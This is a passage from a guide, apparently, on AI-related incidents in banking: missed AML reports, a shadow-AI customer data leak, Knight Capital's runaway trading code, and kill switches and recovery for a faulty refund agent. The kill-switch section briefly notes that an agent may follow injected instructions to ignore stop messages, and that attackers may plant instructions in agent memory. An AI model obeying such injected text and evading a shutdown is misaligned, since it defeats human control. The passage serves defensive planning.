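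Missed reports can also distort current scores. If the software adds points for customers the bank has reported before, a customer it should have reported in 2021 but didn't will have too low a score in 2024. The bank should recalculate current scores after it files the late reports.

The OCC required Bank of America to hire an independent consultant because a bank reviewing its own past decisions has an incentive to find few problems. The consultant must send drafts and final reports directly to the examiners. The consultant must also list every case in which the bank rejected a recommendation to file a report, with the bank's reasons. The OCC can extend the review to more subjects or earlier years if the results justify it.

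### The cost of extra false alarms

Lower cut-offs produce more alerts, more work for investigators and higher costs, as FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch’s $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams* points out. The size of the increase depends on where the bank sets the new cut-off. In the following example, a bank discards 100,000 groups a year, and each investigation takes two hours and costs $120.

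| Groups investigated | Number | Yield | Reports | Cost | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 points | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | $1.2 million | $1,200 |
| Below 15 points | 90,000 | 1% | 900 | $10.8 million | $12,000 |

The bank would need about 12 more investigators for the first row and more than 100 for the second. Lowering the cut-off to 15 is clearly worthwhile. Investigating everything would produce another 900 reports but is hard to justify. Besides costing more, it would delay urgent cases, and investigators who find nothing in 99 files out of 100 are likely to miss the suspicious one, as people did when searching for rare items in images. For the lowest scores, regular sampling and a few extra rules for high-risk customers are a better use of investigators' time.

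The SEC's $7.5 million fine would pay for about 62,500 investigations at $120 each. A large firm that considered only this fine might decide that a high cut-off was cheaper. But the October penalties against Bank of America were more than a hundred times that amount, which makes a high cut-off a bad financial risk.

Merrill could probably have found more suspicious activity without a larger budget, because some groups scoring below 20 points had higher yields than some groups scoring above 20. If a firm moves 1,000 investigations from groups with a 4% yield to groups with a 12% yield, it finds 80 more reportable cases in the same number of hours. The firm would still have to deal with the lower-yield groups it set aside, so this is only a temporary measure while it hires more investigators.

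## Community Bank: customer data entered in an unapproved AI tool

On 5 May 2026, Community Bank, a Pennsylvania bank with about $1.7 billion in assets, learned that an employee had put some customers' information into an unapproved outside AI tool. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, reported the incident to the SEC. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the report as the first of its kind to result from shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools. Merrill Lynch and its parent controlled the software that failed and could repair it, but a bank may not have a contract with the company that holds data entered in an outside tool.

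### What happened, by date

The most reliable account is CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). US public companies use Form 8-K to announce important events.

- 5 May: The bank became aware of the incident, took steps to secure the information and began an investigation with outside cybersecurity advisers.
- 7 May: CB Financial Services decided that the incident was material, meaning important to investors, because of the volume and sensitivity of the information.
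- 11 May: The company filed its report. It said that the exposed information included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, that it was notifying customers as the law required, and that it was in contact with regulators.
- 8 June: The bank said that it had reached the AI vendor before a model could train on the data, according to Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*.
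- 27 July: CB Financial Services (2026) announced a quarterly profit of $4.3 million, with no mention of the incident in its commentary.

The company's May report does not explain how the information got into the tool. According to Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI*, an employee uploaded a file while preparing a presentation, using a personal account on a personal device. The bank already offered an approved AI tool. Tearsheet dates the upload to May, but the company has given a date only for the discovery, so the upload could have happened earlier.

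Other accounts conflict with the company's documents. The OECD's *Community Bank Data Breach Caused by Unauthorized AI Application* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists Ohio among the states where the bank operates, but according to the July results, its branches are only in southwestern Pennsylvania and West Virginia. The website I Am Not the Product suggests that customers' Social Security numbers were in an AI company's training pipeline, which is hard to reconcile with the bank's account in June. The vendor has not publicly confirmed either version.

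In its May report, the company did not name the AI tool or give the number of people affected. A company that lacks required details when it files must add them later in an amendment. MarketBeat's *CB Financial Services (CBFV) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) shows no amendment up to 14 August. The list may be incomplete, though, because it also omits the July results, which companies normally file on the same form.

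Law firms began looking for clients within weeks. CohenMalad's *CB Financial Holdings Data Breach Investigation, Lawsuit* invited customers to get in touch if they had received a notice, and ClassAction.org's *Community Bank Data Breach* did the same on behalf of lawyers considering a class action. Neither announced a lawsuit. Wilson Sonsini notes that in some places customers can each claim a fixed sum without proving harm. At $100 each, for example, a leak affecting 20,000 people could cost a bank $2 million.

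The July results show no sign of large costs or of customers leaving. Deposits, excluding those bought through brokers, grew by $69.5 million in the quarter. Spending on contracted services was $54,000 higher than a year earlier because of outsourced information security, but the company did not link this to the incident.

### Finding out what the employee sent

A bank that discovers such an upload first needs the exact file. The employee's memory of it is unreliable because a spreadsheet may have hidden columns or a second sheet, which the AI tool also receives. Investigators also need everything the employee typed, every answer the tool gave and the time of the upload. They can then match the file against customer records to list the people affected, and check whether the employee uploaded anything else.

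If the employee used a personal account and device, the bank's logs may show at most that the file left its systems. The bank then depends on the employee to open the account and show its history. An employee who fears dismissal may delete the conversation first. Deleting it destroys the best record of what happened and does not guarantee that the vendor has deleted its copies. Staff therefore need to know in advance that they should report an upload at once and delete nothing.

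The employee should immediately turn off any setting that lets the vendor train on conversations, although this may not cover conversations the vendor has already collected. Investigators can then export the conversation, photograph the account's settings and keep an encrypted copy of the file. The bank should also suspend the automatic deletion of its own email, network and device logs. After that, the employee can delete the file, the conversation, any shared links to it and anything the tool has saved in its memory about the user. These steps can take less than an hour if the bank has rehearsed them.

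### Getting an answer from the vendor

The bank should contact the vendor the same day. The vendor's agreement is with the employee, so the bank may have no contractual right to demand anything, and the bank and the employee should make the request together. The request should identify the file by its name, upload time and hash, because attaching the file would send the customers' data a second time.

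The incident is more urgent if the employee used a personal account. Vendors generally promise business customers not to train on their data, but may train on conversations in personal accounts unless the user opts out. Under a policy it announced in August 2025, for example, Anthropic keeps consumer conversations for up to five years if the user allows training, and usually for 30 days if not.

A message confirming that the vendor has "deleted the conversation" leaves most of the important questions open. The bank should ask for a signed and dated statement that answers these:

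- Which copies did the vendor make, including extracted text, search indexes, safety-review records and backups?
- Did any employee or subcontractor view or receive the data?
- Did the data enter a training set, and has any model trained on that set?
- When did the vendor delete each copy, and when will the remaining backups expire?
- Does any court order or law require the vendor to keep a copy?

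The last question matters because a vendor may be unable to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing the copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. If a bank employee had uploaded a customer file to a personal ChatGPT account that summer, the bank could not have had the file fully deleted at the time and could only have asked who had access to the preserved copy.

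### Why deletion is hard to verify

The bank cannot search the vendor's computers, so it has to rely on the vendor's statement that the file was deleted. An honest vendor can still be wrong if it has lost track of a copy. A large business customer can negotiate a right to audit, but a bank whose employee used a personal account has little bargaining power. It can check only that the file no longer appears in the employee's account.

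Once a model has trained on the data, the vendor cannot remove it from the model by deleting a single record. Training adjusts billions of weights slightly in response to each piece of text, and no single weight contains a customer's Social Security number. The model can still reproduce some of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early language model, including people's names and contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document. A model trained on trillions of words will usually retain little of a single spreadsheet, but the bank cannot rule out that it retained some customer data.

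Asking the model for a customer's number and getting no answer proves little, because a different question might work. A more sensitive test comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers planted invented secrets in training data and measured how likely the model considered each one compared with the alternatives. If *N* is the number of possible secrets and *r* is the true secret's rank when the model orders them all by likelihood, then:

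exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

There are about a billion nine-digit numbers. If the model ranks the true number first, its exposure is about 30. If the model has learned nothing, the true number typically falls near the middle of the ranking, where its exposure is about 1.

A bank could rarely use this test on a vendor's model because the test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to exact pieces of text, which vendors often do not provide. The bank would also have to send the real Social Security numbers to the vendor again.

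The surest way to remove the data is to retrain the model without it, starting from a version that never included the file. This can cost millions of dollars for a large model, so researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing model to suppress the unwanted information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. The treated models kept 21% of the information they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers stored each weight with only four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, which showed that the methods had hidden much of the information without removing it.

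If Community Bank's account is right, its most valuable step was therefore probably contacting the vendor before the file was used for training. Vendors generally collect conversations for some time before training a new version on them, so a bank that acts within days has a good chance of getting the file removed in time.

### US notice duties

Several US notification requirements can apply to the same leak, and their deadlines run from different events. In the table below, the typical range for state laws comes from Wilson Sonsini, and the other rows follow the federal rules.

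| Duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Community Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to investors through the SEC | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Due by 13 May, filed on 11 May |
| Notice to the main federal bank regulator | The bank determines that an incident has seriously disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours | Probably did not apply |
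| Federal notice to bank customers | The bank concludes that misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible | As soon as possible | Notices under way by 11 May |
| State notice to customers | Usually the discovery or determination of a breach | Often 30 to 90 days | 4 June to 3 August, if counted from 5 May |
| SEC rule on notice to customers of brokers, advisers and funds | The firm learns of actual or likely unauthorised access to customer information | 30 days | Does not cover banks |

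#### The SEC's four business days

The deadline for reporting to investors runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. The SEC requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay, and CB Financial Services made it in two days.

The company called the incident material but said it expected no material effect on its finances. The two statements are compatible, because investors may care about lawsuits, regulators and lost trust before any of these appear in the accounts. The data was also unusually useful to criminals. Andrew Hoog of Board Cybersecurity called it "a full identity-theft starter kit" (Intelligize, *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar*). *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for 'Shadow AI'* (Ervine, 2026) cites Wilson Sonsini's point that an incident can be material without an outside attacker.

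Reporting was the safer choice, although a company in this position might have argued that the rule did not apply. The rule covers unauthorised events on or through a company's information systems, and the upload reportedly came from a personal device. But the SEC's definition includes systems a company uses as well as those it owns, and the customer information presumably came from the bank's records.

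#### The bank regulators' 36 hours

US bank regulators adopted the 36-hour rule in 2021 to learn quickly about events that could stop a bank from working. It applies if an incident materially disrupts services to a large share of customers, threatens a major business line or endangers financial stability, or is reasonably likely to do any of these. Community Bank said its operations, payments and customer access continued normally, so the data leak probably did not meet this test.

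If the rule had applied and the bank had reached that conclusion at 10 a.m. on 5 May, the notice would have been due by 10 p.m. on 6 May, the day before the company decided whether the incident was material. A bank therefore can't wait for its securities lawyers before considering this rule.

Guidance that the bank regulators issued in 2005 fits the case better. Under it, a bank should inform its main federal regulator as soon as possible once it learns of unauthorised access to, or use of, sensitive customer information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The guidance sets no deadline in hours.

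#### Notices to customers

Under the 2005 guidance, the bank also notifies customers if its investigation finds that misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible. If a vendor proves that it deleted a file within hours and that nobody opened it, the bank could argue that misuse is not reasonably possible. A vendor's promise without proof is weaker support for that argument.

State duties generally depend on where each customer lives, not where the bank has branches. If a Community Bank customer had moved to Ohio, Ohio's 45-day limit could therefore apply, and it would have expired on 19 June. Pennsylvania requires notice without unreasonable delay but sets no fixed deadline for notifying customers. Both states make allowances for banks that follow the federal guidance. The bank still needs a table of customers by state within the first few days to work out its deadlines.

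In 2024, the SEC added the 30-day limit to Regulation S-P, its rule for customers of brokers, investment advisers and funds. The compliance date is 3 December 2025 for larger firms and 3 June 2026 for smaller ones. A large broker that made the same discovery on 5 May would have had until 4 June to notify customers, unless it investigated and found that substantial harm or inconvenience was not reasonably likely. The rule also requires firms to ensure that their service providers report breaches to them within 72 hours. An AI vendor that serves only an employee's personal account would probably not count as the firm's service provider, so the broker could not rely on it to report a breach.

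Nonbank lenders may have to notify the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days if a leak affects at least 500 people. Firms licensed by New York's financial regulator may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours. European and Indian authorities have their own reporting rules. A bank can avoid missing a deadline by recording the time of each decision from the first hour, including any decision that a rule does not apply.

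### How much shadow AI remains

Most figures on shadow AI come from companies that sell products to control it. *I Am Not the Product* cites a 2025 report by the security company LayerX, which found that 77% of employees had pasted company information into AI tools, and that 82% of these had used personal accounts. It also cites Zscaler, another security company, which counted 4.2 million data-loss violations involving AI tools in one year. That count includes violations involving Microsoft Copilot, which many employers approve, so it does not measure shadow AI alone.

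Trends are more informative than single figures, because a vendor's methods are likely to distort each year's result in similar ways. Netskope, which also sells security software, reported in its *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) that the share of workplace AI users with personal AI accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. This suggests that approved tools replace much of the unapproved use, although the data cannot show how much of the fall was due to blocking. At the 47% rate, a bank with 500 AI users would still have 235 people using personal accounts.

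### Which measures would have helped

#### Approved tools

Community Bank's approved tool did not prevent the upload. Corey Gross, an executive at the banking software company Q2 Holdings, told Tearsheet that employees who bypass an approved tool show managers that it does not meet their needs. He argues that banks buy AI tools before they understand the work they should support, and that stricter policies do not solve this. Q2 sells technology to banks, but banks can follow his advice to ask employees why they used another tool without buying anything.

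Employees may choose unapproved AI tools as much from habit as for their quality. In a survey of about 2,000 British employees that Microsoft published in October 2025, 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Asked why, 41% said they were used to these tools in their private lives, and 28% said their employer provided no approved alternative. A better tool helps the second group more than the first. Microsoft sells such tools, so it benefits if employers draw this conclusion.

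#### Blocking

A bank can block well-known AI websites on its own network and computers within a day. This stops casual use but has no effect on a personal phone using a mobile connection. If the bank offers no good alternative, blocking can make things worse, because an employee who would have used a monitored work computer may send the file home instead. AI features also appear in software the bank already allows, often through a routine update. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises banks to train staff to recognise these features, and warns against relying on a vendor's security certificates alone.

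#### Data-loss filters

A data-loss filter blocks files and messages leaving the bank if they contain sensitive information. Searching for the Social Security numbers of the bank's customers works better than flagging every nine-digit number, which would also catch US bank routing numbers and cause many false alarms. The filter can store the customers' numbers as hashes, but it must compute them with a secret key. Otherwise, a thief who stole the hashes could quickly try all billion possible numbers and recover the originals.

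If the Community Bank employee used a personal device, a filter on the AI website would not have stopped the upload. A control would have been useful where the file left the bank, perhaps as an email attachment, on a memory stick or through a cloud folder. Even then, the employee could have photographed the screen.

#### Training

Training makes rules clearer, but it may change behaviour less than banks hope. The closest good evidence concerns phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 staff of a US healthcare provider over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. Clear instructions might work better for uploads to AI tools, because the employee is not being deceived as a phishing victim is. Even so, a bank should not count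 on training to stop most uploads.

#### Less data in reach

The strongest protection against this kind of leak is to keep Social Security numbers out of files that do not need them. A presentation rarely needs anyone's number or birth date. If the bank's reporting system had removed both by default and required a manager's approval to include them, the same upload would probably have exposed much less. A bank's AI assistant should likewise send a model only the data each question requires.

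This takes more work than writing a new policy, because the bank has to change reports that many departments use and find old copies on shared drives. It can start with the reports that cover the most customers. The bank can test this by asking an ordinary employee to prepare a presentation and counting how many real Social Security numbers they can download without asking anyone.

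## Knight Capital: stopping and recovering a system that acts on its own

Software that keeps acting can repeat an error every second until someone stops it, whereas a bank may have days to limit the harm from an employee's single upload to an AI tool. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at the US broker Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but an AI agent could fail in much the same way, and the SEC's 2013 order describes the failure in unusual detail.

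### An old program on the eighth server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for retail investors' orders on 1 August, so Knight wrote new code to let its customers take part.

Knight intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A flagged order would go to the exchange's new programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

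Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the change.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No written procedure required a second person to check the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the event. Today a program could compare the hashes of the code on all eight servers within seconds.

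### The warnings and the trades

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The firm therefore missed an hour and a half in which it could have fixed the fault before losing any money.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

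The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The trades moved prices by more than 10% in 37 stocks, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes works out to about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. These rates are only averages, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Some accounts give the loss as $440 million, Knight's first estimate.

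Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. If the position grew steadily, it passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind during heavy trading.

### A rollback that spread the fault

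Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff searched for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders still carried the flag, which then started Power Peg on those servers too.

Staff made matters worse by rolling back the newest code but not the flag, though removing new code is a sensible first guess in many software failures. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever the cause, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

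In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then it had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Stopping a runaway AI agent

NIST's current guidance on incidents is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It describes what an organisation should achieve but leaves out detailed instructions, because these change too often and differ too much between organisations. It covers only cybersecurity incidents, so a failure like Knight's, which involved no attacker, would probably fall outside it.

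The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) mainly covers how companies and government share information about AI incidents, such as how someone detected the problem and which systems it affected. A bank can use both documents, but it has to write the steps for stopping its own agent.

Suppose a bank has an agent that normally makes 600 refunds a day, averaging $60 each. After an update, the agent misreads the reply "pending" from the payment system as a failure and sends the refund again. It now makes 40 wrong refunds a minute, which costs $2,400 a minute. The loss is:

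loss = wrong refunds per minute × average refund × minutes until they stop

| | Fast containment | Slow containment |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 2 minutes, by an automatic count | 45 minutes, after customers call |
| Deciding to stop the agent | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Making the stop take effect | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Total time | 4 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Wrong refunds | 160 | 3,600 |
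| Loss before any recovery | $9,600 | $216,000 |

In the slow case, half of the loss occurs after the bank knows about the fault, so better monitoring would not reduce that half. A fixed limit would help in both cases. If the payment system blocked the agent from paying out more than $50,000 a day, payments would stop after about 21 minutes, even if nobody was watching.

#### Detect

The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The bank can similarly compare refunds with disputes. Each dispute should lead to at most one refund, so the first duplicate should trigger an alert, long before the total looks unusual.

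In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a technology consultant and former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, says he thinks most institutions using AI have not defined abnormal behaviour. Without a definition, he argues, nobody would use the kill switch until the damage was done.

A count of refunds per minute also misses slow faults. An agent that makes one wrong refund an hour would lose $1,440 a day without setting off the alarm. Staff need to check a random sample of refunds against the original disputes every day to catch these errors.

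#### Decide who may stop it

Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state which roles may disconnect systems or shut them down. They note that senior leaders may make this decision for critical services. Waiting for their decision can be too slow when an agent moves money. An article from Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the authority has to exist before an incident, because a model can repeat a fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices a pattern.

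Suppose pausing the agent costs $12 a minute in staff time and delays. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, pausing the agent is cheaper than letting it run when *p* × $2,400 is more than $12, or when *p* is above 0.5%. The person on duty should therefore pause the agent on a weak suspicion and investigate afterwards.

The bank can let anyone on the operations desk pause the agent but require a senior manager to approve a restart, because a hasty restart can begin the losses again. It should also promise not to penalise staff for a false alarm, or they may wait for proof that something is wrong before pausing the agent.

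#### Remove its permissions

Typing "stop" to the agent is not a reliable control. The model may misinterpret the message, or it may be following injected instructions to ignore such messages. The stop functions in the software that runs agents also have gaps. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of agents, compares several of these products, including the three in this table.

| Software | What the operator can stop | What may continue | What it can restore |
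|---|---|---|---|
| A2A, a protocol for communication between agents | One task at a time | The task itself, since cancellation may fail | Nothing |
| LangGraph | One run or many | An action that has already started | The agent's earlier state |
| Microsoft's Semantic Kernel | A group of agents, or the program running them | Agents that have already received their messages | A saved copy of the process |

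None of these functions can bring back money that has left the bank. The payment system should therefore cancel the agent's key, so that it rejects every new request whatever the agent does. The survey *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends freezing queues and blocking the agent's outgoing connections. If 200 refunds are already waiting in a queue, cancelling the key may not stop them.

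An agent may also have passed parts of its work to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a system in which cancelling an agent's authority also cancels every key derived from it, including its sub-agents' keys. Without such a system, staff have to find and stop each sub-agent separately. They should then try a one-cent refund with the old key and confirm that the payment system rejects it.

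*AIR* (2026) describes another design, which builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's normal operation. The agent could then correct small errors faster than a person could. But this depends on well-written rules and on the agent's reasoning, and that reasoning may itself have failed, so the bank still needs a kill switch outside the agent's control.

### Kill switches between slow and off

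A kill switch can have several settings. Meghji recommends "graduated controls" that first slow the system, then restrict it, then require human approval, and only then stop it completely. The table applies these settings to the refund agent during the fault.

| Setting | Effect on the refund agent | Largest loss per minute | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | One refund a minute | $60 if refunds are of average size | Wrong refunds continue |
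| Restrict | No refund above $20 | $800 at 40 refunds a minute | Larger genuine refunds have to wait |
| Human approval | A person approves each refund | Depends on how many errors reviewers miss | Reviewers cannot keep up with a runaway agent |
| Full stop | No refunds | $0 for new requests | Every customer has to wait for the fallback |

If each review takes 84 seconds, as in the earlier example of human approval, the bank would need 56 reviewers to keep up with 40 proposals a minute. Human approval only works here if the bank also limits how fast the agent makes proposals.

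The bank can start with any of the settings. For duplicate payments, it should go straight to a full stop, because the money may be hard to recover and a short delay harms few customers. Throttling is better when the evidence is unclear and the system does useful work, such as when an assistant's answers have become slightly less accurate since the morning.

### When stopping does harm

Switching off a system can itself cause an incident. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, including 1,000 fraudulent ones that average $200. Its fraud model starts wrongly blocking 2% of legitimate payments but still stops 70% of the fraud. The bank also has an older set of rules that stops 40% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate payments.

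| Choice | Fraud let through per hour | Honest payments blocked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty model | $2,500 | About 830 |
| Switch it off and approve every payment | $8,300 | 0 |
| Switch it off and decline every payment | $0 | About 41,600 |
| Use the older rules | $5,000 | About 80 |

The older rules are probably the best choice for a few hours. Each hour, they let through an extra $2,500 of fraud but refuse legitimate payments from about 750 fewer customers. Approving everything could soon cost more than the table shows, because criminals test stolen cards and would notice that the checks had stopped.

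The bank also has to know whether its payment system approves or declines payments when no fraud score arrives. A programmer may have chosen this default years ago, and the people operating the kill switch may not know what it is. They should find out by testing it.

Trading has the same problem. Disconnecting Knight's router after five minutes would have prevented most of the unwanted trades, but the firm would still have held a large position and needed a separate plan for selling those shares without moving prices further. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that stopping an AI agent may be impractical when doing so would cause large economic losses.

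For refunds, the fallback can be a team of trained staff. Handling 600 refunds a day at five minutes each takes 50 hours, a day's work for about seven people. If the bank has only two trained people, it should decide in advance which customers come first, such as those whose accounts are overdrawn because of a disputed payment. The OCC (2026) suggests testing such arrangements in the resilience component of its guide.

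### From evidence to restart

#### Save the evidence

As soon as the agent has lost its permissions, staff should save its state, before anyone restarts or repairs it. A restart can erase the agent's working memory, and an update can overwrite the settings that caused the fault. They need copies of:

- the exact version of the model, instructions, code and settings
- the conversations and the documents the agent retrieved
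- anything the agent had stored in its memory
- every request it sent to other systems, and their replies
- the permissions it held at the time.

If a supplier runs the model, the bank should ask the supplier the same day to keep its logs and the model version in use. Nelson and colleagues also advise recording what the responders do and protecting those records from alteration. At Knight, such a record would have shown that the fault spread just after staff removed the new code. Recorded times help lawyers work out when any legal notices are due.

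#### Diagnose away from live systems

Knight's staff looked for the cause in the live trading system. The bank can instead look for it by rebuilding the agent from the saved copies and connecting it to a fake payment system, where a wrong refund moves no real money.

Because the agent's output varies, a single replay may not reproduce the fault. If the fault appears in one run out of 50, investigators need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

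Investigators should then change one part at a time. If the update included a new model and new instructions, they can test all four combinations of old and new. If duplicates appear only with the new instructions, whichever model is running, the instructions are the likely cause, and the bank has to check every other agent that received them.

Besides finding the faulty sentence, the bank needs to look for underlying causes, as Nelson and colleagues recommend. In this example, the payment system accepted two refunds for one dispute, and no test before the release included a "pending" reply. If the bank only corrects the wording, a different misunderstanding could cause the same losses again.

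#### Roll back a matching set

The bank should restore the model, instructions, code, settings and message formats as one set that it has tested together. Nobody had tested Knight's old code with the new use of the flag. If another system has changed the format of its messages to the agent since the update, the older version of the agent may misread them.

Rolling back an agent does not undo its actions and can even repeat them. According to *Airlock*, LangGraph can return to an earlier point in a task, but it then reruns every later step. If one of those steps is a refund, the customer could receive the money twice. Giving each refund a unique reference, like those for the AI assistant's disputes, would prevent this.

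Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of tampering or damage before using them. For an agent, this check includes backups of its memory. If an attacker planted an instruction there three weeks ago, last week's backup will contain it too.

#### Test the repair

*The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* recommends turning each incident into a permanent test. For the refund agent, testers can make the fake payment system reply "pending", reply late, or not reply at all, and run each case several hundred times. They should also send a duplicate refund directly to the payment system to confirm that it would reject the duplicate if the agent failed again.

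The test should cover the response as well as the repair. Staff can reproduce the original fault in the test system and measure how long they take to detect it and revoke the agent's key. If they take 25 minutes, the bank is not ready to restart the agent, even if the agent's instructions are better.

#### Restart in stages

The bank can return the agent to service with a small share of the disputes while staff handle the rest.

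| Stage | Share of disputes | Refunds a day | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6 | A person approves each refund and finds no serious error for two days |
| 2 | 10% | 60 | Staff check every refund afterwards for five days |
| 3 | 50% | 300 | Staff check a sample, and totals match the disputes for a week |
| 4 | 100% | 600 | Normal monitoring, with the new limits still in place |

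The early stages can reveal an obvious fault but cannot show that the agent is safe. Five days in stage 2 produce 300 refunds, too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, which would mean six wrong refunds a day at full volume. The daily payment limit therefore has to stay in place.

Knight also released its code in stages, but nobody confirmed at the end that all eight servers had it. Before each stage of an agent's release, a program should check that every copy of the agent is running the approved version.

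### Compensating customers

In the slow case, the bank has made 3,600 wrong refunds. It may be entitled to take the money back, but some customers will have spent it in good faith. A sudden withdrawal could leave them overdrawn or make a rent payment fail. The bank should write to customers first, give them time to repay and cancel any fees that its error caused.

Recovering every payment may not be worthwhile. Suppose each attempt costs $25 in staff time and succeeds 70% of the time. For a $60 refund, the bank can expect to recover $42 and gain $17. For a $20 refund, it would recover $14 on average and lose $11, so it should let the customer keep the money.

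Other customers may have lost money because the bank stopped the agent. For example, someone whose genuine refund arrived four days late may have paid overdraft interest. These customers are harder to find because they do not appear in a list of wrong refunds, but the bank can search for disputes that were open during the shutdown and compensate those who lost money without waiting for complaints.

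A program that reverses 3,600 payments can make errors as quickly as the agent did, so staff should run it on 20 accounts and check the results before running it on the rest.

### Reviewing more than the last fault

Nelson and colleagues recommend writing a report after recovery that covers the incident, the response and the lessons learned. They also advise sharing many lessons as soon as they emerge, because recovery from a serious incident can now take weeks or months. If investigators learn on the first day that the payment system accepts duplicate refunds, the teams running other agents should hear about it before the final report.

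Knight could have learned from an error in October 2011, when, after a weekend test, one of its trading desks mistakenly went on using test data to quote prices on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Ten months later, the router did. The SEC criticised Knight for limiting its changes to preventing the exact same problem.

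A useful review of the refund incident would list every system at the bank that can pay out money without a person's approval. For each system, it would state what limits the total paid out, who can stop the system at 3 a.m. and how long stopping it takes. The bank can then give each missing control an owner and a deadline.

### How prepared US banks are

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 230 people who work in US banking. Respondents chose, from four options, the area of AI incident response in which their institution was least prepared. About 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. The other 28% chose compensating customers or preparing for attacks.

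The first two answers together make up 72%. American Banker's June headline about the survey turned this into a claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches and failure reporting. Wolters Kluwer (2026) had already made part of that claim in its own press release, which described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

The question does not support either statement. A bank with a well-tested kill switch may still be weaker there than in the other three areas, and a bank without one may consider its reporting even worse. The respondents were also individuals, some of whom may work at the same bank. The survey does show that bankers more often see stopping and reporting AI failures as their main weakness than the other two areas. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, so it benefits from concern about such gaps.

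Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about kill switches in routine examinations. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that a kill switch a bank has not tested in production "isn't a control". An examiner could therefore ask when the bank last stopped a live AI system, how long it took and whether the fallback worked.

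## The Hugging Face intrusion: responding to an incident at an AI supplier

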